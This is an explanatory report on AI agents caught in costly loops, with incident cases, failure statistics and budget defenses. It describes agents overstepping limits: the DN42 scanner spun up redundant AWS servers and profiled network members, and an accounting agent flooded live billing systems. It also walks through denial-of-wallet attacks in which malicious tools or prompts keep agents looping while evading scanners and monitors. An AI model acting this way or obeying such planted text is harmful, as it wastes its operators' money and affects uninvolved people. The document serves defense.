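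Three annotators then labelled the same traces independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.24 in the first round, then rewrote, split and merged the definitions until they reached 0.88. The final list has 14 kinds of failure. A language model given the same definitions labelled the large collection, and its agreement with the human experts was 0.77.

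Two of the 14 types of failure relate directly to cycles. Step repetition, which means needlessly redoing completed steps, accounts for 15.7% of the failures. Failing to recognize the conditions that should end the interaction accounts for 12.4%.

These percentages, however, must be shares of all failure labels rather than of runs, because the 14 shares add up to about 100% even though one trace can have several failures. Since a trace can receive each label only once, the share of traces with step repetition is 15.7% times the average number of labels per trace. It would be 31% with an average of two labels and 47% with three. Either label can also apply without an endless cycle. An agent that repeats one finished step and then moves on gets the same label as one that repeats it for an hour.

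Cemri and colleagues classify both failures as problems of system design rather than poor coordination between agents. They also conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures on their list. The models they studied, such as GPT-4o, are now old, so that conjecture needs testing on newer ones.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) provides a partial test by applying the same 14 categories to agents that carry out investigations. With Gemini-3-Flash, step repetition was still common, but it appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Incorrect verification distinguished the two groups much better, appearing in 66% of failed traces and 14% of successful ones. Some repetition may therefore be a normal part of exploring a problem. These results don't contradict the 15.7% figure, which has a different denominator, but they weaken the case for treating every repeated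 step as a fault.

Another objection is that the list leaves out many kinds of failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorts failures from GitHub and the research literature into 65 types. Types with no counterpart among the list's 14 account for 63% of the GitHub cases and 67% of those from the literature. The exact share depends on the method. When the researchers inspected 50 cases individually, they judged that the older list could not express 39 of them, compared with 33 under the general mapping. If the count from Cemri and colleagues' traces also missed 63% of failures, step repetition would fall from 15.7% to about 6% of the total. That is probably too low, because the GitHub cases include problems with building and maintaining systems that would rarely arise in a benchmark run. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* acknowledges that the older list draws finer distinctions about coordination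 between agents.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) goes further and argues that step repetition requires a shared process, so it doesn't arise when each agent has its own context. That may be true of step repetition in the narrow sense, but separate agents can still cycle. Ash and Flux had separate machines and memories, and they exchanged messages for nine days. In the shop, separate contexts would make the handoff cycle harder to notice, because neither agent would have a record of the whole route.

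The labels themselves are also somewhat uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, gave three additional judge models the final answers of runs along with the correct answers, and the judges disagreed about why runs had failed. They saw less information than a judge that reads the whole trace, so the result doesn't overturn the 0.77. But it suggests that the shares are only approximate and that the gap between 15.7% and 12.4% may not mean much.

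## What have runaway runs cost in practice?

Test runs show how agents fail, but not how much money those failures cost users. The largest public collection of real cases is in *Token Budgets*, by the independent researcher Sajjad Khan (2026). It has 110 entries about overspending from 21 open-source projects, dated 2023 to April 2026, and Khan counts 63 of them as confirmed incidents. The largest loss among them, reported by a single user, was about $2,150. Accidents described elsewhere have cost much more.

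### A catalog of overspending

Khan started with agent projects on GitHub that had at least 1,000 stars, a rough measure of popularity. A project qualified if it had a setting for budgets or token limits, or if a user had filed a report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' public problem reports for terms such as "infinite loop", "runaway" and "token limit". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate reports because they documented a loss or a jump in token use, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's admission of the wider problem.

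Besides the 63 confirmed incidents, the catalog has 28 entries in which maintainers conceded that a spending control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and 5 mixed cases. Khan also sorted all 110 by their main mechanism:

| Main mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Spending hidden or misreported | 22 | 9 |
| Context that keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
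| Stored data that keeps growing | 13 | 5 |
| Budget feature missing | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation fan-out | 11 | 6 |
| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

In delegation fan-out, an agent hands work to several others at once. One danger is that these workers overspend a shared budget because they check it at the same time. If $1 is left and two workers check the balance before either spends, both can make an 80-cent call, for a total of $1.60.

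These counts include feature requests and maintainers' comments, so they don't show that 27 of the 63 incidents were retry loops. The grouping, which Khan calls exploratory, is also uncertain. A second rater sorted the entries without seeing Khan's choices, and their agreement on the mechanism had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.44. The two raters agreed well on hidden spending (0.78) and media costs (0.65), but the other groups overlapped. Retry loops lead the table by five entries, which is too small a margin to mean much at that level of agreement.

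The raters did much better on a simpler task, labelling each entry as a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a feature request or a maintainer's comment. They agreed on 101 of 113 ratings, for a kappa of 0.837. That agreement doesn't support the number 63, although Khan uses it that way in one table. 82 of the 110 entries have a bug label, and Khan explains elsewhere that the 63 come from a separate editorial grouping, which can't be reconstructed from the labels. The 110 entries are therefore firmer evidence than the 63.

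Neither number measures how often agents overspend. Khan searched for overspending in projects chosen partly because someone had complained about it, and nobody knows how many runs went well. The catalog also misses an unknown number of accidents because it leaves out closed products and anything a company recorded only on its own systems. It does show that the same kinds of trouble occur in projects that different people built separately.

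To check that the search terms hadn't created the pattern, Khan took a second sample of 20 popular agent projects without requiring any sign of cost trouble. Khan collected 3,461 problem reports, read 186 of them, and found qualifying reports in 12 of the 20 projects (60%, with a 95% interval from 40 to 77%). This is the share of projects with at least one such report, not the share of runs that go wrong. One person classified the reports, reading only the title and first comment for more than half of them.

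There are 18 entries for 2023, 25 for 2024, 52 for 2025 and 15 for the first four months of 2026. Khan doesn't treat the rise up to 2025 as a sign that agents were getting worse, because the number of frameworks and users grew quickly over the same period.

The catalog contains no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user had paid. Khan is not cautious enough in taking this as evidence that fixes come too late. Several fixes did arrive within two days of a complaint, but a user whose budget stopped a loop in time had little reason to file a report, so a search for failures would rarely find such cases.

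Many of the losses are modest. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days on a loop in the program's history compression. At least ten similar reports followed between August and December 2025. Users may not suspect compression when their bill rises, since it normally lowers the bill.

### Three bills

In the most expensive case, reported by Google's security firm Mandiant, an accounting agent ran up a cloud bill of about $50,000. The agent entered a runaway loop and made more than 15,000 high-cost calls to online services in under an hour, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026). No attacker was involved.

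Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, attributes further details to the same report. The agent was reconciling a ledger for a global financial-services company when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record by itself. The problem resembles the one with order 4417, but each attempt cost far more. Neither account explains how anyone noticed the loop.

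The agent averaged more than four calls a second, at about $3.33 each. At the $5 per million input tokens in the earlier coding example, $3.33 would buy about 670,000 tokens. A loop that waited for each reply could hardly process that much text four times a second, so the agent was probably making many calls in parallel or paying for services other than a language model. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the amount.

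A coding agent ran up a bill of just under $500 for Reed Albergotti, technology editor of the news outlet Semafor. He had used the agent, OpenAI's Codex, for months at little cost. According to *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026), a software fault erased his Codex chats, and he reinstalled the program and asked it to revive an ambitious project. The agent then reviewed the same data over and over on a computer at home while he spent two weeks in Europe with a poor connection.

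He found out when he returned and saw that OpenAI was charging him $5 at a time, on some days more than 20 times. The total works out to nearly a hundred charges, and OpenAI gave no refund. Codex's explanation was that the agent had taken the project's prompt "too literally", although Codex had written that prompt. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence, so what triggered the repetition is less certain than the repetition itself and the bill.

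*AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes a run that cost $6,531.30. DN42 is a network on which hobbyists practise running the technology behind the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an agent asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could index the network for its user. It said that its key to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers, would expire the following week. Members told it to read the registration guide. It later submitted its own request and set up servers on AWS. The operator shut it down after 24 hours, writing that the charges on the card were too high, and proposed starting a smaller agent with a restricted key.

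Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the bill to retries. The agent had planned five large servers for a job that one server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. When the setup failed, the agent ran the same one again, and each attempt created more servers and load balancers (which spread traffic between servers). Cross adds that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

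Cross mistakes Lan Tian, who wrote about the agent, for its operator, so these details need some caution, but the arithmetic is consistent with them. For five servers to run up $6,531 in 24 hours, each would have to cost about $54 an hour, many times the normal price for that size. Duplicate equipment, data traffic or both must therefore have made up most of the bill. Members of DN42 may have caused some of the charges deliberately, because they tried to mislead the agent and trap it in endless generated text.

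Most of this money went to servers rather than the model. A token cap on the agent would not have covered that spending, and rented servers keep costing money until someone deletes them, even after the agent stops.

### Harm that isn't on the bill

The accounting agent also disrupted business transactions that were in progress. Churchill blames its permission to write directly to live billing databases, which is plausible, but a flood of calls can also block other work even if every entry is correct. Online services commonly limit how many requests an account may make per minute, and all programs on the account share that limit. The agent averaged at least 250 calls a minute, so a limit of 300 would have left an average of at most 50 a minute for all the company's other programs.

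Programs whose requests are refused may retry, which uses up more of the allowance. Khan's second sample includes one report, from a project called VoltAgent, of rate limits making an overrun worse. A single report is weak evidence, although users may be less likely to report a slowdown than a bill.

Repeated writes can do more lasting damage. Suppose the shop's agent finally asks a payment service to refund order 4417. The service pays, but its reply gets lost and the harness reports a timeout. The agent tries again, and the customer receives the money twice. Repeating a lookup wastes only the price of the call, but repeating a refund, an email or a purchase changes something outside the agent, and stopping the run won't undo it. The extra servers in the AWS case are an example, if Cross is right about the retries.

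Some payment services let the caller attach a unique number to a request and ignore any second request with the same number. This helps only if the harness reuses the number when the agent retries. An agent that writes each request from scratch may well make up a new number, and the service then can't recognize the duplicate.

Other people can also lose time. DN42's members had to deal with the agent's requests, discuss its plans to scan their machines, and ask for a way to opt out. The agent also built a website with notes on people's behavior in the network's chat channel. None of this appears on the operator's bill, and the members had never agreed to take part.

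### Why automatic top-ups and alerts don't stop a run

A prepaid balance limits what an agent can spend with one provider. When the balance reaches zero, the provider refuses the next call, whatever the model writes. Automatic top-up removes that limit by charging the customer's card whenever the balance runs low. People turn it on so that long jobs don't stop halfway through, but the provider can't tell a long job from a loop, so it refills the balance for both.

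Limiting the size of each automatic top-up doesn't limit total spending. Albergotti's $5 charges were small enough to overlook, and he had never limited how often they could recur. Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, had his account set to refill in steps of $1,000, and Mint reports that a weekend of coding with Claude cost him that much. Jenkins blames agents that drift from the task and make mistakes, so this may not have been a loop. Many of his employees have to ask for approval when they reach a spending limit, but he had no limit himself.

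An alert leaves the run going until someone reads it and acts. The final loss is roughly the amount that triggers the alert, plus the rate of spending multiplied by the delay. The delay includes the time it takes for charges to appear in the billing system, for a person to see the message, and for that person to find and stop the right program. The rates in these cases differ enormously:

| Case | Rate of spending | Time to spend $1,000 |
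|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | at least $50,000 an hour | about a minute |
| DN42 scanner | $272 an hour, on average | 3.7 hours |
| Albergotti's agent, on its worst days | about $100 a day | 10 days |
| Claude Code compression loop | $59 a day, on average | 17 days |

If each owner had set an alert at $1,000 and the billing figures had arrived six hours late, the accounting agent would have spent its full $50,000 before the alert went out. The DN42 scanner would have spent about another $1,600. The Claude Code user lost $235 in total, so the alert would never have gone off. A $50 alert would have helped that user a great deal, because the six-hour delay would have added only about $15, but it would hardly have helped the accounting company.

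Churchill makes the same argument about the accounting agent and proposes a limit that the program checks before each paid action. Khan adds that even software that tracks spending as it happens may notice an overrun only after a call has gone through. Khan's paper presents a budget library for the Rust programming language, which refuses any call that would exceed the limit. Albergotti more modestly advises limiting automatic top-ups, which most users could do the same day.

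## Can an outsider push an agent into a costly loop?

An outsider who can get text into an agent's context can often keep the agent working, and the agent's owner pays for the extra turns. Security researchers call an attack that makes its victim pay for useless computation "denial of wallet". The idea comes from cloud services that charge for each request, where an attacker can run up the bill by sending more of them. With an agent, one request may be enough, because the agent itself repeats the work. The attacker exploits the same weaknesses that cause accidental losses, but can also repeat the attack and adjust it to stay under a limit.

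OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, lists the problem as "unbounded consumption" among the ten main risks for applications built on language models. SC Media's *OWASP warns of 'unbounded consumption' risks in AI models* describes the 2025 entry, which already included denial of wallet alongside attacks that make a service unavailable. SC Media reports that unbounded consumption is sixth in the 2026 list. The security company Invicti writes that it was previously tenth, and that OWASP now treats it mainly as a cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends almost nothing to trigger expensive computation. In the new entry, OWASP recommends cost controls that count tokens, spending caps, and circuit breakers that stop an agent when it passes a limit. Limiting the number of requests is no longer enough, since a single request can start a run of a hundred turns.

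### What the attacker controls, and what can grow

An attacker can reach an agent most easily through a document, because the agent may read a web page, email or file that anyone could have written. A message can come from a user or another agent. To control a tool's reply, the attacker has to run the outside service behind the tool or break into it. Whoever runs that service usually also writes the tool's description, which is in the context from the first turn, so a malicious description can influence the model before it calls any tool.

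None of this requires access to the victim's systems. Zhang and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who controls one tool's replies but has no password, no access to the victim's files or network, and no control over the model.

The attacker can raise the bill in three ways. Let turn i have pᵢ input tokens and oᵢ output tokens, and let the provider charge a for each input token and b for each output token. A run of N turns then costs

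(a·p₁ + b·o₁) + (a·p₂ + b·o₂) + … + (a·p_N + b·o_N).

Long tool replies increase the input per turn, and requests for detailed analysis increase the output. Anything that gives the model a reason to continue increases the number of turns.

These increases reinforce each other because the harness resends both the tool replies and the model's own output. Zhang and colleagues price Mistral Small 4 at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. At those prices, resending a piece of output four times without caching costs as much as generating it. Extra turns add the most cost when a run is already long, because the total input grows with the square of the number of turns.

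### Why a true and relevant reply can keep a run going

Suppose a customer asks the shop's agent to change a delivery address and to confirm before finishing that all the shop's records are up to date. The agent changes the address on its first turn, then calls a status tool. The tool correctly returns "pending" because other customers are also changing their details and there is always another update in the queue, so the agent checks again.

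The reply is accurate and correctly formatted, and it answers the question, so it contains nothing that a filter for false or harmful content should reject. But the agent has to decide whether one more check is worth the money, and the reply doesn't include the information needed for that decision. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model chooses its next tool based on the state of the task, while only the harness has access to the running cost.

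Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026), in *OverServe*, tested attacks of this kind. Their victim is a software company that sells access to an agent by subscription, so the company pays for extra model calls and the customer doesn't. The malicious customer supplies a request and also an outside status tool that the company has agreed to add. In one set of tests, they kept the model and the task the same, limited the agent to 40 turns, and varied the other conditions:

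| Condition | Median tool calls |
|---|---|
| Status tool added, ordinary request | 4 |
| Request for confirmation, no status tool | 7 |
| Both, with no updates under way | 5 |
| Both, with ten updates and then no more | 37 |
| Both, with updates that never stop | 40 (the limit) |
| Both, with updates that never stop, but the tool checks only the version it saw first | 22 |

Neither half of the attack did much alone. With an ordinary request, the agent never called the status tool. One employee could therefore reasonably approve the tool, and another could reasonably approve the message, and the attack would still get through. Five industrial scanners flagged none of 22 such tools, and four research detectors each flagged between zero and six.

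The last row suggests a partial repair, which is to have the tool check a fixed version of the records so that later updates can't change the answer. With this repair, the agent stopped normally, although it still made more than four times as many calls as it did when no updates were under way. The repair would also help an honest customer of a busy shop, whose request could cause the same loop by accident.

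### Why the published multiples can't be ranked

One of the earlier studies of such attacks, *Breaking Agents* (2024), pushed agents into repeating actions or taking irrelevant ones. Shapira and colleagues cite a success rate of over 80% for its infinite-loop attacks. The study's attacks often made the task fail, so a user had a good chance of noticing. Later attacks let the agent finish. *OTora*, for instance, describes attacks that keep the result correct but make the agent reason more or use tools more.

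*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that changes only the text a tool's server shows the model, so that the model makes a series of long calls before it receives the real result. Under attack, Llama-3.3-70B wrote very long tool requests but still completed 96.2% of one set of tasks, compared with 98.1% without the attack. Models that reviewed the runs for suspicious behavior flagged fewer than 3% of them, probably because each step looked like part of the job. The attack also slowed other work on the same machine to about half its normal speed, harming users who had never called the tool.

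Two further results come from Zhang and colleagues' survey of the field. *Overthinking Loops in Agents* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used tools arranged in cycles to increase token use by up to 142 times. In *Autonomy Comes with Costs*, Luo, Dai and colleagues searched for flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many generated inputs and watching how it behaves. They found 36 flaws that could exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents, and they attribute the flaws to a lack of comprehensive controls on resource use.

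| Study | Attacker's access | Setting | Measure | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Text from one tool server | Emulated agent, single-tool tasks, six models | Output tokens, relative to a normal run | 658× |
| Lee and colleagues | Tools that lead back to each other | Agents using MCP tools | Tokens, relative to normal use | 142× |
| Luo and colleagues | Inputs to the agent | 20 open-source agents | Number of flaws | 36, in 16 agents |
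| Yu and colleagues | A request and a tool | Selected tasks with simulated services | Calls or requests, relative to a normal run | 93.88× |
| Zhang and colleagues | Replies from one tool | Six model families | Session input, relative to the first call's input | 14,293× |

The studies count different things and divide them by different baselines, so their results don't show that the attack in the last row is about 22 times as powerful as the one in the first.

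The multiples in Zhou and colleagues' results depend heavily on the baseline, so a model that normally writes very little will have a large multiple even if the attack makes it produce fewer tokens than other models. The 658× figure comes from Mistral Large, whose average output on one set of tasks rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. That was the lowest output under attack among the twelve combinations of model and task set. The highest was 90,298 tokens, from Seed-32B, which normally wrote 950 tokens on those tasks, so its multiple was only 95.

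The turn limit that researchers set also affects the measured increase. Yu and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B create a chat channel and post a message. Its tool calls rose to 10 times the normal number in a comparison with a 40-turn limit, and to 40 times in one with a 200-turn limit. Their largest increase, 93.88 times, came from Claude Sonnet 5, which went from 29 requests to a median of 2,722.5 on another benchmark. Across five sets of office tasks, the average increase was 10.3 times, and for Sonnet 5 alone it was about 4 times. They selected the attacks they report partly for the number of calls they caused, so even these averages don't indicate what a random attempt would achieve.

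### What a malicious tool can cost

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, some under attack and some with harmless tools, on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. Several of these models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently. Each session began with an empty history and a trigger of only a few tokens. For each one, they computed an amplification factor,

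(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁,

where p₁ is the complete input of the first call in the same session. The highest value, 14,293, came from Mistral-Large.

This factor can be large without any attack. The earlier coding example has a factor of 28 after ten turns and 2,080 after a hundred. If its starting prompt had 50 tokens instead of 5,000, the factor after a hundred turns would be about 198,000, even though the model would process slightly less text. Much of such a large factor therefore comes from a short first call.

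Comparing attacked sessions with harmless ones is more informative. The median harmless session on Mistral-Large had a factor of 23.7, so the worst attack, at 14,293, was about 600 times as high. That increase is still alarming, but it is much smaller than 14,293-fold. With GPT-4o, one harmless session reached 208.7.

At the providers' list prices, the most expensive session cost $3.40. Only 69 attacked sessions and nine harmless ones ran on paid services. Those attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average, and 51 of them cost more than $0.10. The most expensive harmless session cost $0.025. These amounts are small next to the accounting agent's $50,000, but the researchers capped turns and spending in their live tests. An attacker could also start many sessions, and a thousand at the average price would cost the victim $820.

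Most of the difference seems to come from how long the agent keeps running. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs of the most direct attack ended within two turns, with an average factor of 22.6. An attack that started with small, ordinary-looking replies and made them larger later averaged 385.7. In a separate test where every session had exactly four turns and four tool calls, the attacked sessions cost between 12% less and 31% more than harmless ones. The model also can't be relied on to end the run early. With one type of attack, the median Llama session stopped after the first call, but the worst had a factor of 2,436.5.

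Retained history also raises the cost. Zhang and colleagues compared keeping, deleting and compressing it. A fixed program wrote the compressed summaries, so compression needed no extra model call, and there was no summarizing model that could be manipulated into preserving a long reply. Keeping everything cost up to 35.9% more, but the median difference was only about a hundredth of a cent per session because the sessions were short and used cheap models.

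Compression can remove most of the attacker's padding without the failures that deletion caused. It reduces the input per turn, but it doesn't limit the number of turns or the length of the model's output.

### Four limits in the harness

A harness could ask a second model to approve each step, but such guard models can themselves be overloaded by text that prolongs their reasoning, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues found in *From Shield to Target* (2026). Zhang and colleagues instead use ordinary code to check four limits before the next model call. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed settings. The moderate ones are:

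| What the harness limits | When it stops the run |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | Over 20,000 tokens on one turn, or 50,000 in the session |
| Growth of the input | A rise of over 10,000 tokens in one turn, or of over 2,000 if that is also more than three times the first turn's input |
| Tool use | More than 5 turns in a row with tool calls, 3 calls in one turn, or 15 calls in total |
| Cost | More than $0.10 in the session |

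They first replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three settings, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. The growth limit was responsible for most of the early stops. When they switched it off, five of the six types of attack ran until turns 4 to 6 instead of turn 2 or 3, and cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before they stopped.

This is an easy test because a recording can't adapt to a defense, so the researchers constructed seven more cases around the known thresholds. In most of them, the input grew too slowly to trigger the growth limit, but the other limits still ended those runs. The most expensive cost $0.105, which is over the $0.10 limit because the harness can block the next call but can't undo the one that crossed the limit. The harness stopped 23 of 25 live attacks before the next call, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

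An attacker can still waste money when a limit stops the run. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack used as much of an allowance as it could and usually still completed the task. A $0.10 limit on each session lets the attacker waste nearly $0.10 each time they start one. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a provider limit on each account and a company limit on each application, with the tightest limit taking precedence.

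The limits also affect honest users. The growth limit stopped only 2 of 1,050 harmless test cases, but the moderate limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps, always at turn 6. The earlier coding example would also be interrupted, and even without that limit it would exceed 20,000 input tokens on turn 9. Zhang and colleagues say that developers should set their own values rather than copy these.

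The researchers then changed the rule so that a long series of tool calls counts against the agent only when its retained history is also growing abnormally. The revised rule interrupted none of the 60 tasks, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers used those same tasks to design the rule. The four limits together still stopped all 41 recorded attacks, though the $0.10 cap also stopped 7 of the 60 tasks before they finished.

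Few tool projects seem to have such limits. Zhang and colleagues searched the code of 3,830 public repositories for MCP servers and related software and found any sign of these safeguards in only 71, none of which had all four kinds. We can't tell from this how many agents are unprotected, because the limits belong in the harness and the search mainly covered the tools' side of the connection.

### Releasing money as the work advances

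Raising the spending cap for everyone would let more long tasks finish, but it would also let attackers waste more money. Zhang and colleagues tried raising the cap only after the agent made progress. A session starts with a cap of $0.10. The harness raises it to $0.13 when the agent passes seven of ten milestones, and to $0.16 when it passes all ten. The harness checks the milestones itself, so a claim of success from the model or a tool can't raise the cap.

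They compared this policy with a fixed $0.10 cap on 24 legitimate workflows, using Mistral Small 4 and switching off the other three limits:

| Result | Fixed cap | Spending tied to progress |
|---|---|---|
| Completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the cap before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

Of the 21 workflows with a usable result under both policies, nine had different outcomes, and the flexible budget did better in all nine. If the policies were equally good, a split that lopsided would occur about 0.4% of the time.

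The size of the advantage is less certain, because the estimate comes from one model and depends on the order of the runs. When the fixed-cap run came second, the provider could reuse cached text from the first run, which made it cheaper, and it completed 9 of 12 workflows instead of 4. The flexible budget completed 11 of 12 in either position, so its lead shrank from seven workflows to two when the fixed-cap run came second. Zhang and colleagues have withheld their code and data to prevent misuse, so nobody else can rerun the analysis yet.

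The comparison also changed two things at once, because the flexible policy both tied spending to progress and allowed up to 60% more of it. Agents might have completed just as many workflows under a fixed cap of $0.16. Unlike that cap, the flexible policy limits an attacker to $0.10 in a session that never reaches a milestone, but the test didn't measure this benefit because none of the 24 workflows contained an attack.

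Milestones are practical only where the harness can check them. The tested workflows had exact answers that the researchers knew in advance. A coding agent's test suite could serve the same purpose, as long as the agent can't edit the tests, but a report or a conversation with a customer has no list of exact answers to check against.

This defense is less effective against Yu and colleagues' attack, because the useless checking continues after the real task is complete. By then the agent would have passed every milestone, and the harness would have released the full $0.16. The cap would still end the run, but a harness that can verify the last milestone could end it there, before the agent spends the rest of the budget.

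## What do limits on turns, time and money prevent, and what do they miss?

A budget is a fixed allowance of turns, tokens, time or money, and the harness stops the run when the allowance is used up. This works without diagnosing what went wrong, so it can end loops that nobody anticipated. But a budget limits only the resource it covers, and an agent uses several at once.

| Limit on | What it stops | What gets past it |
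|---|---|---|
| Turns | A loop that keeps calling the model | A tool that never answers, or a few very expensive turns |
| Tool calls | Repeated lookups and retries | Repetition inside one reply, or a background job that one call started |
| Tokens | Growing history and long replies | Charges for servers and other paid services |
| Elapsed time | Hung tools and slow loops | A fast loop that spends a lot before time runs out |
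| Money | Expensive runs, if the harness can see every charge | A cheap loop that lasts for days |
| Delegation depth | Workers that start workers in a long chain | Hundreds of workers on the same level |
| Concurrent workers | A sudden burst of parallel calls | An endless series of workers, one after another |

The experiment with faulty tools shows why agents need a time limit as well as a turn limit. Iannillo and colleagues limited each run to 3,000 seconds and a fixed number of turns or steps. Under faults, the larger model left 20 runs unfinished, and the time limit ended 18 of them.

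A 30-second timeout on each tool call handles a hung tool better than a 50-minute limit on the whole run, because the harness can return an error to the model and the agent can still report the problem.

A time limit is much less effective against a fast loop. The accounting agent spent about $50,000 in under an hour, so at that rate a ten-minute limit would still have allowed more than $8,000 in spending. A spending cap would have been the right limit there, but it would not have stopped the nine-day exchange between Ash and Flux, which cost little.

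Depth limits also don't cap how many tasks can start at the same depth. Bubble, a platform for building web applications, limits how many times one workflow can start another in a chain. In an example from Bubble's *Infinite recursion protection*, the depth limit is 10, but a single workflow can start 1,000 others because all of them are at depth 1. An AI agent that starts a worker agent for every item on a list would get past a depth limit in the same way.

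### Current defaults

Limits with similar names may count different things. Iannillo and colleagues allowed 40 rounds in the MCP-Bench loop, 40 turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 25 "super-steps" in LangChain. Super-steps are the unit used by LangGraph, the LangChain framework that runs agents as graphs of connected steps. The LangChain agent alternated between a model step and a tool step, so 25 super-steps were about 12 turns.

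According to LangChain's *Graph API*, steps that run in parallel share one super-step. A graph that starts a hundred workers at once therefore uses only one super-step of its limit.

The experiment's limit of 25 was LangGraph's default at the time. LangChain now gives the default as 10,000 super-steps for versions 1.0.6 to 1.1.3 and 10,007 from version 1.1.4 onward, about 400 times as many. Its troubleshooting advice, *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*, still suggests "a higher" limit of 1,000 for complex graphs, which is now 90% lower than the default.

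OpenAI's SDK is much stricter, with a default limit of 10 turns in version 0.6.0, according to Tessl's *Core agents*, a third-party reference. OpenAI's *Running agents* says that a handoff changes the active agent but continues the same loop. The shop's refunds and delivery agents would therefore share one turn count if they kept handing the case back and forth in a single run.

Some teams set limits in a proxy, a program that passes requests from agents to model providers. LiteLLM is one such proxy, and its *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes optional caps on the number of model calls and on dollars spent per session.

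| Software | Default limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, from version 1.1.4 | 10,007 super-steps | Raises an error |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, version 0.6.0 | 10 turns | Raises an error; later documentation also offers a fallback answer |
| Anthropic's agent software | No cap on turns or spending | Stops the run, if the developer has set a cap |
| LiteLLM | No session cap unless the developer sets one | Refuses further model calls |

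LangGraph's default step limit will stop an endless loop, but possibly not before a large bill. An agent that alternates between model and tool steps could make about 5,000 model calls before reaching the limit. If compression held each call to 100,000 input tokens, those calls would process 500 million input tokens and cost $2,500 at $5 per million, without caching. A developer who sees that LangGraph has a limit might reasonably expect it to prevent a bill that large.

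LiteLLM's session counters expire after an hour by default. If the hour starts with the first call, a $5 session cap becomes a cap of $5 an hour, or $120 a day. If each call restarts the hour, the counter clears only after an hour without calls. Developers with long-running agents should check which rule applies and set the expiry time accordingly. LiteLLM also needs a session label on every request, and an agent that can choose a new label can get a new allowance. LiteLLM can reject calls without a label, but the harness, not the agent, should assign the label.

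### Reserving the money before the call

A spending cap can hold exactly only if the harness sets aside enough money before each call. Khan's budget library does this in four steps:

1. Estimate the most that the next call could cost, from the length of the input, the maximum length of the reply and the provider's prices.
2. Refuse the call if the estimate is larger than the money left.
3. Otherwise subtract the estimate from the budget, then make the call.
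4. When the provider reports the actual cost, return the difference. If the call fails, keep the whole reservation, because the provider may still charge for it.

To see why this holds, let B be the budget, S the total cost of finished calls and R the total of reservations still open. The harness accepts a new call with reservation r only if

S + R + r ≤ B.

When the call finishes at a cost of c, R falls by r and S rises by c. As long as c is no larger than r, settling the call can't increase S + R, so total spending never exceeds B.

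Many systems instead count only the cost of finished calls, so the call that crosses the limit still goes through. LiteLLM works this way. Its sample error message shows a session with a $5.00 cap and $5.0032 in spending.

That overshoot is tiny, but an overshoot can be as large as the cost of the last call. In the earlier coding example, the input for one turn costs 2.5 cents on turn 1 and $1.02 on turn 100, without caching. Checking the budget only after each call therefore allows the largest overshoots late in a long run.

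Khan tested several limits on an agent that kept retrying, running each design 30 times with a budget of 2 cents. LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI (another framework for groups of agents) only limited the number of steps. Two other designs added up costs after each call. All five exceeded the budget in every run, while the library that reserved money before each call never did.

A step limit doesn't measure dollars, so it's not surprising that it failed to hold a dollar budget. Khan included step limits because developers use them as a substitute for spending caps. In a related test with a budget of 0.54 cents, spending under the step limits reached up to 14 times the budget. The 30 runs weren't really independent, because Khan set the temperature to zero and each design behaved almost identically every time. A separate set of 160 runs at four temperatures provides better evidence for the library,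 which never exceeded a budget or wrongly refused a call.

Enforcing a budget doesn't require an elaborate library. With one agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs.

### The cost of a cautious estimate

A reservation that is too low lets the run exceed its cap, so most reservations have to be higher than the actual cost. Khan's default method estimates the token count from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. Over 5,190 calls, it reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5 times.

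The extra money comes back after each call, so this doesn't raise the bill, but it can stop an agent that could still afford to continue. Khan added the library to Rig, a framework for building agents in Rust, and gave an agent 40 tasks and a budget of 5 cents. The agent completed 22 tasks for 4.04 cents, and the library blocked the other 18.

Those 22 tasks cost about 0.18 cents each. In this run, the library reserved 5.64 times the actual cost, or about 1.04 cents for a typical task. Only 0.96 cents remained, so the agent stopped with enough money for roughly five more tasks. With a cap of $5 instead of 5 cents, the same leftover would be a negligible share of the budget.

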